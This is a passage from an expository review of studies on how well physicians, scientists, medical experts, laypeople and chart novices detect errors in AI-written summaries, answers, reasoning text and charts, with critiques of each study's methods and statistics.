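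False alarms do occur in such ratings. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, had clinicians at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, rate summaries from a cancer-care app. The clinicians gave no negative ratings for accuracy, completeness or faithfulness, but some reported errors in doses. It turned out that the model had never received the medication data they expected to see. (The researchers work for the company that makes the app, which is another reason to treat the ratings with care.)

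The objection is harder to answer for omissions. The Stanford researchers wrote that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review" and hadn't changed immediate treatment decisions. But they learned about these omissions from the physicians' feedback, so any that the physicians missed could not appear in the data. The finding would have been the same no matter how many they missed.

The physicians' impressions of their own efficiency were also unreliable. More than 65% thought the tool had saved them time, but the measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes per summary and wasn't statistically significant. Their reports of lower exhaustion may still be accurate, since work can feel easier without getting faster.

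Pilot results also depend on which texts physicians rate. The Stanford physicians gave feedback on 100 of 1,274 drafts. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians rated 356 of 7,545 notes from an AI scribe, a tool that drafts a note by listening to the consultation. The rated notes look worse than the rest if physicians mostly rate the ones that annoyed them, and better if physicians skip rating on their busiest days, when they also check notes least.

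Comparisons with human writing avoid some of these problems, because a rater's blind spots affect both kinds of text. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* reports that clinicians who compared summaries of simulated primary-care records found 11 inaccuracies in those written by AI and 12 in those written by clinicians. This is decent evidence that the two were about equally accurate, as long as AI errors are no harder to see than human ones. If fluent writing hid some of the AI's errors, its true count would be higher than 11.

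A reviewer's instructions can matter even more than the reviewer's skill. *One note in three* (2026) reports an audit of 565 notes written by three commercial AI scribes. The auditors had AI models search for possible errors, then told two other models to refute every one they defensibly could. With the same model and evidence, the share of possible errors that survived ranged from 9.3% to 79.0% depending on how this instruction was worded. Under the strict refutation procedure, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one confirmed failure, and a physician who reviewed 21 findings upheld 20 of them.

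Physicians may be less sensitive to wording than language models are. But "could this summary harm the patient?" and "what is wrong with this summary?" are still different questions for them, because a doctor who has found three mistakes can truthfully answer "no" to the first. The NYU Langone pilot used neither question and didn't assess harm. Small and colleagues call for research on which errors physicians leave in AI drafts and how serious those errors are.

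## Specialists checking AI text about their own research field

Scientists should be about as good as anyone can be at checking AI answers about papers they wrote themselves, because they know the subject, the methods and the source text. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied this case with scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*. The scientists noticed many kinds of error unaided, but at least half of them noticed wrong citations only when given a list of questions that covered citations.

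### Building the list

The researchers built a question-answering system. For each question, it retrieved up to 60 sentences from the scientists' papers, and a language model used them to write an answer. The researchers told the model to use only the papers, cite its sources and say when it couldn't answer. They chose Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small open model from late 2023, because it could run on local computers, as security rules often require, and because they could trace where its errors came from. Leading models of 2026 would probably make fewer of these errors.

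In the first phase, three experts on the research team, with 15 to 40 years of research experience, helped develop a list of errors. Two of them wrote 68 questions about nine of their own papers and commented on every answer. They and the system's developer then labelled the problems described in these comments. Over three two-hour meetings, the whole team, including the third expert, sorted the labels into 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misunderstood questions, poor synthesis, formatting problems and system failures.

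One of the 68 questions asked how engineers had tested a microphone array before using it. The AI answered that the array had worked normally in a test, with only 8 of its 185 microphones needing replacement. The expert called the answer accurate but incomplete, because it left out the main test, which came first and taught the team most of what it learned about improving the array. The expert labelled the answer both incomplete and chronologically wrong. The developer labelled it as lacking detail and crucial information, but did not mark any error in the sequence.

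Martin-Boyle and colleagues present this as an error that the developer missed, but the developer also recorded that something important was missing, and the team's final scheme counts a timeline that leaves out an event as an omission. The developer was also labelling the expert's written comments, so the example doesn't show what a developer would notice alone. It does show why an author is useful, because someone who had never heard of the earlier test could easily have accepted an answer that gave an exact number of faulty microphones. Omissions made up 44% of the errors on questions about how researchers had carried out their work, the highest share for any type of question in the study.

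### Ten scientists, without the list and with it

In the second phase, ten other Langley scientists, with 10 to 45 years of experience, each chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. In two-hour sessions, they read the answers for the first time and thought aloud. They first commented freely, comparing the answers with their papers. Then they assessed the answers using 31 questions based on the list, such as whether the answer had ignored a relevant section and whether every detail of a citation was correct.

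The table below shows how many of the ten noticed some of the main types of error in each part. The counts for the second part appear to leave out errors that a scientist had already mentioned.

| Type of error | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Got details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstood the question | 8 | 1 |
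| Discussed papers in isolation | 8 | 1 |
| Contradicted itself | 5 | 0 |
| Gave incomplete references | 2 | 3 |
| Ignored a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Answered a different question | 1 | 2 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Fabricated all or part of a citation | 1 | 8 |
| Left events out of a timeline | 0 | 1 |

For 30 types of error, the paper gives the number of scientists who noticed each type in the free part and in the part with the list. These numbers add up to 124 for the free part and 35 for the part with the list. Only one type, the incomplete timeline, was noticed with the list but not without it. The largest change was for citations, though its size is uncertain because the paper's table shows eight scientists finding wrong citations with the list, while only five are named in its text.

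In the free part, six scientists said that some answers contained made-up information, but only one to three mentioned each kind. One reported a wrong citation, and only because the mistake was in their own name. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists didn't know how often language models fabricate citations and had little time to check them. Knowing the subject also helps little with checking citations, which a librarian could do just as well.

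The scientists' knowledge mattered more for errors that the list didn't cover. One AI answer described a diffractive optic as changing light through "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion". A scientist pointed out that such devices work by diffraction. This and other open-ended comments led the researchers to add three kinds of fabrication to the list: invented mathematics, false technical content and false claims about the wider field. Because the first version of the list came from experts in only two fields, experts in other fields would probably find more gaps.

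### The list or the second look

All ten scientists first read the answers freely and then used the list. The list may have helped by directing their attention to things they had ignored. But they might have found the same errors by rereading the answers without it, especially once they had finished thinking about the science.

Apart from citation errors, the scientists found few new errors when they looked again with the list. If looking again was what helped, they should have found more errors of many kinds, although some types left little room to improve, since all ten scientists had already noticed a misinterpretation. A fairer comparison is with wrong terms, invented numbers and incorrect notation, each of which only one scientist had noticed at first. With the list, one more scientist noticed incorrect notation, and no more noticed wrong terms or invented numbers. The answers may have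 contained few such errors, or the scientists may have missed them twice. Nobody had a complete record of the errors, so the study can't be used to determine which is true or what share of the errors the scientists found.

The list still seems the more likely explanation for the citation results. Only one scientist had deliberately checked citations in the free part, and the list had specific questions about authors, year, title and other details. The scientists also had the list in front of them as they checked, whereas the AI-trained physicians had taken their course earlier.

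A control group could settle the question. After the free reading, researchers would randomly assign half the scientists to use the list and half to reread the answers for the same length of time without it. Any difference in the new errors they found would be due to the list. A third group could use an equally long list with no questions about citations, to test whether those questions matter or whether any systematic check would work as well. The groups could be small if the effect is large. For example, if 8 of 10 scientists found a wrong citation with the list and 2 of 10 found one by rereading, the difference would be statistically significant (p = .02, Fisher's exact test).

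Such an experiment should also include answers without errors, because a checklist could increase false alarms. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, but *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) measured them in language models acting as judges. The table compares the models' judgments without a checklist and with a list of ten checks, on two sets of texts that people had already labelled.

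| Texts and method | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEdits, no list | 76.0% | 8.9% | 2.05 |
| SummEdits, ten checks | 83.6% | 23.3% | 1.71 |
| RAGTruth, no list | 88.1% | 19.4% | 2.04 |
| RAGTruth, ten checks | 95.0% | 58.8% | 1.42 |

With the list of questions, the models caught more faulty texts but rejected many more sound ones, so they became worse at telling the two apart. Human experts might do better, since they can recognize when a question doesn't matter for a particular answer.

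The scientists also found the list tiring to use. Applying its 31 questions to 12 answers would mean 372 separate checks. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that software could check citations and page numbers first, leaving experts to judge whether an answer has missed the main point. They also propose shorter lists focused on what each expert tends to overlook. This seems sensible, though those tendencies would be hard to identify from a single session.

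### Headache specialists reading one another's summaries

Most experts who check AI summaries of research didn't write the papers being summarized. Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*. Ten specialists from the United States and Canada, with an average of 21.9 years of medical experience, each wrote a summary of 200 to 300 words, with references, answering a clinical question. A version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 answered the same questions in early 2025, using abstracts from the medical database PubMed.

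Each specialist then reviewed all four summaries for five questions that colleagues had answered. The reviewers were not told who had written which summary. For correctness, completeness and conciseness, they started at 10 and deducted a point for each flaw. They rated usefulness directly from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Specialists | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
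| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

The specialists' scores did not differ significantly from Sonnet's on any measure, although the difference in usefulness came close (p = .057). The specialists scored significantly higher than GPT-4o on every measure and higher than Llama on every measure except correctness. Reviewers preferred the specialist's summary in 26 of 50 comparisons. The significance tests treat five reviews of the same summary as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results.

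The specialists' summaries lost the fewest points for misinterpreting the literature (0.18 per summary), leaving out important concepts (0.30) and leaving out key references (0.22). But Sonnet's lost the fewest for hallucinated or fabricated content (0.30) and none for fabricated citations, so reviewers deducted more for fabrication from their own colleagues' writing than from Sonnet's. Some of those deductions may have been for opinions stated without a source, which several reviewers noticed. Others may have been false alarms, but Lozano and colleagues had no independent list of errors to check them against.

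The written comments better show what the specialists' knowledge contributed. One reviewer wrote that the AI summaries quoted their sources accurately but sometimes repeated wrong information from poor ones. Reviewers also objected to doses used in trials but not by doctors in practice, such as 120 mg of the migraine drug atogepant. Someone without clinical knowledge could find that dose in the cited abstract and conclude that the summary was right.

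Other comments concerned errors that took less expertise to spot. Some AI summaries included a false statement that they were systematic reviews. One specialist had written about inhaling "100%" and left out the word "oxygen". Reviewers also complained about references that were old, hard to obtain or not in English, and one found the scoring system time-consuming and not always helpful. As with the Langley scientists, the problems experts noticed did not always fit the categories they were given.

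The reviewers picked out the human-written summary in 32 of 50 attempts (64%), compared with 25% for guessing. In the other 18, they chose Sonnet's summary nine times, GPT-4o's seven times and Llama's twice. Recognizing authorship is a different skill from finding errors, though some reviewers used errors as clues. Four mentioned mistakes typical of AI, such as the claim to be a systematic review, and four mentioned human errors such as typos. One reviewer who correctly identified the specialist's summary thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dosing ranges.

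### When researchers check at all

The Langley scientists and headache specialists had agreed to spend hours looking for flaws. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed what researchers do when checking is up to them. They watched 16 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers use language models for 30 minutes on tasks the participants had already planned, such as finding literature or summarizing a paper. Participants thought aloud as they worked and learned only in the interview afterward that the study was about verification.

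These participants often had much less knowledge to draw on. Ten of the 16 had worked on their topic for a year or less. All 16 compared answers with what they already knew, and they often opened a source when something didn't match. In summarization tasks, participants checked summaries of familiar papers selectively but often accepted summaries of unfamiliar ones without checking, because they trusted the tools to summarize well and didn't think checking was worth the effort. People may therefore check least when they are least able to notice an error from the summary alone. Some participants, however, considered checking essential whether or not they knew the topic.

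Visani Scozzi and colleagues identified seven influences on the decision to check:

- the type of task
- how important checking seemed
- its costs and benefits
- how accurate the answer seemed
- trust in the model
- whether the answer seemed relevant
- whether the conversation was consistent

These influences often acted together. For example, properly formatted references reassured one participant, but another was suspicious because they had seen fabricated references before.

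Six participants pointed out inaccuracies but accepted them without further checking. One saw that a summary named GPT-4 when the paper had used GPT-4V, the version that can process images, and decided that it "amounts to the same thing". She did check where the paper's data had come from, because she needed to know that.

One successful check could also discourage further checking. A participant who had previously received inaccurate quotations looked up a quotation in the original paper. She found its two parts in separate sentences of the same paragraph, concluded that it was correct and didn't check the next two quotations. Her conclusion was lenient, since joining two sentences can change what an author meant.

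Checking sometimes failed even when participants made an effort. Several searched a paper for a phrase from the AI's answer and found nothing, because the model had reworded it. Another participant asked a model for sources three times and received fabricated references. Answers that began by repeating the question seemed relevant, and participants had to read further to find that the rest was about something else. One participant opened a paper that a research tool had wrongly labelled a systematic review, believed the label and discarded the paper. A reader judging the final text would not know that this paper was missing.

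The observations can't show how often researchers check in general. Participants mentioned only conscious decisions, so the observers probably missed most of the quick decisions to accept an answer. Being watched and questioned may also have made participants more careful than usual.

Six participants postponed checking until they needed the information for a paper, a thesis or another part of their research. This saves time if they never use most of what they read. But by then they may have used an unchecked answer to decide which papers to read or which method to try. Visani Scozzi and colleagues also warn that the later check may never happen.

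## Medical experts and laypeople judging the same answers

To measure how much expertise helps, experts and laypeople have to judge the same texts, but the physicians, marketers and scientists described so far all checked different ones. *MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared experts and laypeople on the same 500 answers to health questions, most of them deliberately false. The experts were better at finding the false answers, but both groups made many mistakes.

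### How the false answers were made

The questions came from three public collections. HealthQA contains short questions that medical experts wrote from articles on a health website. MedicationQA contains short questions from the public, mostly about medicines. LiveQA contains longer questions that people sent to the US National Library of Medicine. Each question already had a reliable answer. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the question and this answer, and told it to write a plausible but incorrect answer with one of three types of error:

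- a contradiction of a well-known fact
- a contradiction within the answer itself
- a departure from the question, such as a reply that doesn't really answer it

The full collection has 1,539 false answers, split fairly evenly between the three types, and 538 correct ones. Agarwal and colleagues don't say who wrote the correct ones. If these were the original human answers, some judges may have used the writing style as a clue.

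The researchers recruited 30 experts and 30 laypeople through Prolific, all native English speakers in the UK. The experts had at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine, so they weren't necessarily practising doctors. The laypeople had no such degree or background. Each person had two hours to judge 50 answers, or about two and a half minutes per answer. Three experts and three laypeople judged each answer.

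The instructions defined the three types of error. Judges had to decide whether each answer contained one, name its type, mark the wrong words and give their reasons, so they knew to look for errors. About three-quarters of the answers in the full collection had one. Both conditions make errors easier to detect than in the simulation where physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages.

### What a layperson can see in a false answer

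The instructions to GPT-3.5 included an example about when a mother can feed her baby after labour. The correct answer was as soon as possible, because the baby needs energy, feeding helps with bonding, and it stimulates the contractions that deliver the placenta.

The version that contradicts a known fact says the mother should wait at least 24 hours to breastfeed so that the baby's digestive system can develop fully. A midwife would know at once that this is wrong. A layperson without children might find it reasonable, because the answer gives a biological explanation and nothing in the text conflicts with it. The answer also recommends formula during the wait, which is odd if the baby's digestion isn't ready. A careful reader could catch this without medical training, but could also take the answer to mean that only breastfeeding should wait.

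The self-contradicting version also tells the mother to wait 24 hours, but keeps the reasons from the correct answer, including that the baby needs "immediate energy". Anyone can see that a day's wait doesn't fit an immediate need. But the text doesn't show which half is wrong, so a layperson could rightly reject the answer and still not know when to feed the baby.

The types aren't clearly separated. GPT-3.5 received the same false answer about feeding as its example of both a factual contradiction and a departure from the question. Another example of a departure came from a question about what hydrogen peroxide ear drops would do to a broken eardrum. The answer advised the person to be very careful because hydrogen peroxide can cause damage. This is vague and unhelpful, but an expert who accepted it because it isn't false would have been counted as missing an error.

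### How much expertise added

Agarwal and colleagues scored the judges on precision, recall and F1, the harmonic mean of the other two. They calculated each score separately for false and correct answers, then averaged the two to get a "macro" score. Macro recall is therefore the average of the share of false answers that judges flagged and the share of correct answers they accepted. Random guessing and flagging every answer both give a macro recall of 0.5.

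| Questions and macro score | Experts | Laypeople | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA, precision | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| HealthQA, recall | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| HealthQA, F1 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| MedicationQA, precision | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| MedicationQA, recall | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| MedicationQA, F1 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| LiveQA, precision | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| LiveQA, recall | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
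| LiveQA, F1 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Overall, F1 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Experts' macro recall was 9 points higher than laypeople's on HealthQA, 12 points higher on MedicationQA and 4 points higher on LiveQA. If the sample had the same mix of false and correct answers as the full collection, the HealthQA scores imply that laypeople flagged about 59% of the false answers and experts about 78%, while both groups flagged roughly one in ten of the correct answers. Those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.6 for laypeople and 2 for experts, though the estimate for experts is rougher because it doesn't quite match their reported precision. So experts did better on the HealthQA questions because they missed fewer errors.

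Even the experts did poorly on LiveQA. Its questions average about 42 words, compared with 7 or 8 in the other collections, and often include personal circumstances. One person who met hundreds of people a day at an airport asked how soon they could return to work without exposing others to shingles. The reader must work out what the person needs to know before judging an answer, which may be why expertise helped less. But the sample probably included only about 60 LiveQA answers, of which fewer than 20 were correct, so these scores are imprecise.

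The experts told the researchers that they had combined their medical knowledge with searches of trusted sources, including the clinical reference UpToDate and the website of Britain's National Health Service. Some of their advantage over laypeople may therefore have come from knowing where to look and recognizing the relevant passage. Laypeople could probably close part of the gap with better sources, since search results helped general readers detect false answers.

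The labels used to score the judgments are also uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 between the experts' judgments and the intended labels, and take this to confirm that GPT-3.5 wrote the errors it was told to write. However, the experts were right on only 81% of HealthQA answers and a smaller share of the others. For a yes-or-no judgment with this mix of answers, 81% accuracy can't produce a kappa above about 0.6. Some of the "false" answers may have contained no real error, which would probably have lowered the experts' scores more than the laypeople's. Expertise could then help more than the table suggests.

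Other research also found that laypeople can detect some bad medical advice. In *But it sounded confident*, when a chatbot gave inaccurate advice about a rash, 58% of 115 participants disagreed that it was accurate, compared with 18% and 5% for two pieces of accurate advice about rashes. For chest pain, the figures were 42% for inaccurate advice and 12% and 4% for accurate advice. By contrast, participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. They were giving general impressions of the answers, while Agarwal and colleagues' judges were told to look for errors.

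### Giving the experts' reasons to language models

Agarwal and colleagues also tested three language models as judges: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2. GPT-3.5 scored almost the same as GPT-4, and Llama 2 scored slightly lower. They first posted the paper in September 2024 and kept the same models in the version published in 2026. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, so the finding that models did no better than laypeople is a poor guide to how 2026 models would perform.

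The researchers broke the results down by type of error only for the models. On HealthQA, GPT-4's macro F1 was 0.72 for self-contradictions, 0.65 for factual contradictions and 0.61 for departures from the question. GPT-4 also did best on self-contradictions in the other two collections. This fits the example about feeding a baby, since a judge can find a self-contradiction by reading the answer alone. If medical knowledge explains the gap between experts and laypeople, laypeople should fall behind mainly on factual contradictions, but testing this would require the same breakdown for people.

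The researchers then added the experts' written reasons to the models' instructions. GPT-4's macro F1 rose by 7 points on HealthQA, 5 on LiveQA and 7 on MedicationQA, an average of 6.3. These gains may not show that models can learn to reason like experts, because each reason explained why an expert had judged that answer to be right or wrong, and so could give away the verdict. For example, if an expert had written that newborns should feed straight away, GPT-4 could have judged the answer wrong just by noticing that it disagreed with the expert.

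The HealthQA result also seems to partly reflect a change in response bias. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 57% to 81%, but its macro recall fell from 0.67 to 0.63. If the mix of answers was the same as in the full collection, GPT-4 went from flagging about 47% of the false answers and 13% of the correct ones to flagging nearly all of the false answers and almost three-quarters of the correct ones. Because most answers were false, a judge can score high accuracy by flagging nearly everything. On the other two collections, macro recall rose by 5 and 7 points, so the reasons did help there.

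### A task where background did not help

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people may read this reasoning to check how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers could tell which sentences in the reasoning had influenced later ones. The 80 participants, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, read reasoning by two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, about school-level arithmetic problems that both models had solved correctly.

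To find out what had influenced a sentence, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the later one again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. The researchers set the models to produce the same output every time for the same input, so random variation couldn't explain the change. In each of 50 questions, participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences would change the later sentence if deleted. As a hint, they also saw how the changed sentence would begin.

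Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) scored 28%, and people without one scored 30%. Those with master's degrees did about as well as those with bachelor's degrees. Using AI more often, being familiar with reasoning text and spending longer on a question made no significant difference.

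One problem asked how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice for the earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Most readers would probably choose an earlier sentence that gave the length of each sprint, but deleting that one made no difference, presumably because the model could still get the number from the problem.

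In this task, people had to judge which words had affected what the model wrote next. Knowing arithmetic helps a reader see which statements support a conclusion, but a mathematician would be drawn to the sentence containing the number, like everyone else. Experience with chatbots wouldn't help much either, since users almost never see what a model would have written without a particular sentence. In the health experiment, by contrast, the judges had to decide whether statements about the body were true, which medical training covers.

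Participants often agreed on the wrong sentence. On half of the questions, at least 50% of them chose the same answer, and that answer was right only about 40% of the time. They scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but 21% on Qwen3's, which is below chance, so their intuitions about Qwen3 were misleading.

However, the definition of influence is narrow. If two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, even though the model's output depended on the fact. A participant could therefore follow the argument correctly and still get the question wrong. The experiment also included no errors to find. It shows that people can't reliably reconstruct how the model produced its text, but they might still be able to spot a wrong calculation in it.

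### Crowd workers and experts rating summaries

An older comparison used summaries, and its experts were trained in summarization methods instead of the subject matter. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected summaries that 16 models from 2017 to 2019 had produced of 100 news articles. Five crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and three experts rated every summary with the article in front of them. They gave four ratings from 1 to 5, including one for consistency, which means faithfulness to the article. The experts had all written about automatic summarization, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis.

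The correlation between the two groups' ratings was close to zero. The researchers illustrate the disagreement with three summaries of a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace.

| Summary | Consistency: experts | Consistency: crowd | Fluency: experts | Fluency: crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Factual inconsistencies | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
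| Accurate but repetitive | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The crowd workers rated the inaccurate summary slightly higher for consistency than the accurate but clumsily repetitive one. They seem to have formed a general impression of each summary and used it for every rating. These examples were hand-picked, but the crowd workers' ratings showed similar patterns across all four qualities in the whole collection.

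In the first round of ratings in the same collection, experts agreed with one another slightly less than crowd workers did (kappas of 0.41 and 0.49). The experts' agreement rose to 0.71 only after they had reviewed their largest differences while looking at one another's scores. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) uses the collection to show that experts agree much more than crowd workers do, but the crowd workers had no second round, so the comparison combines the effects of expertise and discussion. No one planted errors in the summaries, so the ratings don't measure what share of errors either group caught.

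In *STORYSUMM*, too, the people who found more errors had experience in checking faithfulness, not in the subject of the stories. Subbiah and colleagues found that easy errors tended to concern the main events, while hard ones were often small details or subtle changes of meaning. The researchers caught 93% of the summaries with easy errors but only 52% of those with hard ones, measured against the sentence-by-sentence labels.

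Crowd workers may not represent laypeople in general, because they are paid by the task and so have a reason to hurry. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared people and models at sorting texts into categories, and found that crowd workers agreed with the human coders less than language models did. A crowd's low score can therefore reflect carelessness as well as lack of knowledge.

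Recent research on medical summaries tends to give experts and laypeople different tasks, so it can't measure how much expertise helps. In *PERCS* (2025), medical experts checked 2,000 summaries of biomedical abstracts against their sources, while other readers rated the summaries written for people like them. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, radiologists judged that 83% of 120 summaries represented the original findings very or extremely well. Patients rated their own understanding, and 98% felt confident in it. Because nearly all of them felt confident, their ratings can't be used to tell the summaries that radiologists rated highly from the rest.

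In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each looked for false information in the same 70 chatbot answers and 70 physicians' answers. These were answers to questions about medicines, not summaries. The beginner flagged 32 of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator 23 and the expert 39, so flags did not rise steadily with expertise. The expert flagged 7 more chatbot answers than the beginner and 8 more physicians' answers (12 compared with 4). The expert may have found real errors in both sets, or may simply have been readier to flag answers.

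## People without visualization training checking charts and their descriptions

AI systems often answer questions about data with a chart and a few sentences describing it. To check those sentences, the reader has to read the chart correctly and judge whether it is misleading. The people who most need an AI to draw their charts often have no training to do either.

In *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), people compared 1,187 AI-written captions with their charts. They found at least one factual error in 82% of the captions, and in 81% of those by GPT-4V and Bard, the strongest models tested. These models are long out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the types of error are still useful to know. Examples from a chart of voter turnout by ethnic group include a wrong percentage, a claim that turnout was falling "sharply" when the decline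 was gentle, and a statement about Vietnamese voters, whom the chart didn't show separately.

A reader who checks the description against the chart has to assume that the chart is right. The reader can catch the wrong percentage by following a point on the line across to the axis. The word "sharply" is harder to check, because the reader has to decide how steep a sharp decline is. The statement about Vietnamese voters is an unsupported addition, and anyone who looks for these voters in the chart will see that they are missing.

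### Two tests of chart reading

The Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT) measures how well people read well-formed charts. It has 53 questions about 12 common types of chart, and a shorter version, Mini-VLAT, covers similar abilities. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists the general public's results from the original test. About 95% of people could read a value off a line chart, but only 15% could read an absolute value off a stacked area chart, which stacks coloured bands. Random guessing would get 25% right, so many people may have made the same mistake, such as reading the top edge of a band as its value.

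CALVI, the other main test, covers charts that contain errors or could mislead. To see how it differs from VLAT, suppose one shop sold $92,000 of goods last month and another sold $96,000. In a VLAT-style question, the reader would see two bars on an axis that starts at zero and have to say how much the second shop sold. They would follow the top of the bar to the axis and answer $96,000.

In a CALVI-style question, a reader might see the same sales on an axis that starts at $90,000 and have to judge whether the second shop sold about three times as much as the first. The second bar is three times as tall, so a reader who compares heights will say yes, even though the second shop sold about 4% more.

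Comparing heights is a quick and correct way to read a well-formed bar chart, so a person can get a high VLAT score without ever checking where an axis starts, and then misread the misleading chart. Checking where the axis starts would prevent this, but it wouldn't help with a chart that left out the shop's two worst months. Every value shown would be correct, and the reader would have to ask what was missing.

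### Twenty novices and 60 sessions with ChatGPT

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) observed 20 people without visualization training as they made and interpreted charts with ChatGPT. The participants were 18 to 30 years old, and 14 were students. None had formal training or professional experience in data science, visualization or graphic design, and none had experience making charts with tools such as Excel or Python.

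Each participant received data on either films or cars and completed three tasks, which made 60 sessions. One task was to show a film investor which genres typically perform better. Participants had no time limit and wrote down three to five insights at the end of each task. Three researchers with experience in visualization design then used 64 codes to label what ChatGPT and the participants had done in the conversations. They settled every disagreement by discussion, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed independently.

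In 26 of the 60 sessions, ChatGPT produced at least one chart that was unusable or hard to use, or the participant wrote down a false insight. Of the 178 charts, 22 were unusable and another 20 allowed little or only trivial interpretation. The average chart had 1.89 design flaws. The most common were missing units (70 cases), labels that didn't suit the data, such as scientific notation for money (68), and axes that didn't start at zero (50). This is often reasonable in a line chart, so some of these 50 charts may not have misled anyone.

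The researchers also labelled some of ChatGPT's problems as fatal, meaning that they could mislead the user or invalidate a chart or its interpretation. In 52 sessions, they found at least one fatal problem in how ChatGPT had carried out the request, such as changing something the participant hadn't asked about or describing features that the chart didn't have. This is twice the number of sessions with bad results (26) because it includes problems along the way, many of which didn't spoil the final chart or insight.

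Participants wrote down 11 false insights, a fairly low 4% to 6% or so of the total, assuming three to five insights per session. None of the 11 came from ChatGPT's text, so these were the participants' own misreadings. Ten came from charts with design problems, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the poor charts misled people. This is plausible, but the average chart had almost two flaws, so most of the correct insights probably came from flawed charts too.

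ChatGPT made mistakes in interpreting 33 charts. In one case, it made claims about film budgets beside a bar chart that showed only return on investment. The data could have supported those claims, but a reader couldn't check them by looking at the chart. ChatGPT also described visible patterns, such as a "sharp decrease", for 53 charts, but gave facts such as the highest or lowest value for only 9. A reader can check the highest value in seconds, but careful readers may disagree about whether a decrease is sharp.

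### How often participants checked

On average, participants rated their confidence in ChatGPT's results 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction 3.93. Eight gave a chart's clarity as a reason for trust. One of them called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although the charts in that person's sessions averaged 2.4 design flaws.

Eight participants also expressed doubts about ChatGPT. One said it always got things wrong, some of them "pretty big". Yet in all 60 sessions, the researchers found only three attempts to verify the data. These participants mostly asked ChatGPT for its equations or how it had combined the figures. The questions were relevant, but they were put to the system the participants were trying to check. In a conversation the paper reproduces as an example, ChatGPT described a chart as colour-coded when it wasn't.

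Three attempts in 60 sessions is a very low rate, but it doesn't measure what share of the errors participants noticed. A participant could have compared a chart with the data file without telling ChatGPT, or noticed a flaw and decided that it didn't matter. The researchers report that participants tended to react only when a problem was visible. Overlapping dots and unreadable labels are visible, but the choice between an average and a total usually isn't.

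Two participants who worked on the film data ran into this problem. Both asked for changes in budgets and box-office takings over time, and both received line charts of almost identical design. The trends went in opposite directions because ChatGPT had plotted the yearly average for one participant and the yearly total for the other. Invented numbers show how this can happen:

| Year | Films | Average budget | Total budget |
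|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 10 | $20 million | $200 million |
| 2010 | 50 | $15 million | $750 million |

A line chart of the averages falls while one of the totals rises, and both are accurate. A participant who saw only one chart could read every point correctly, confirm that ChatGPT's description matched the line, and still draw the wrong conclusion about whether films had become more expensive to make.

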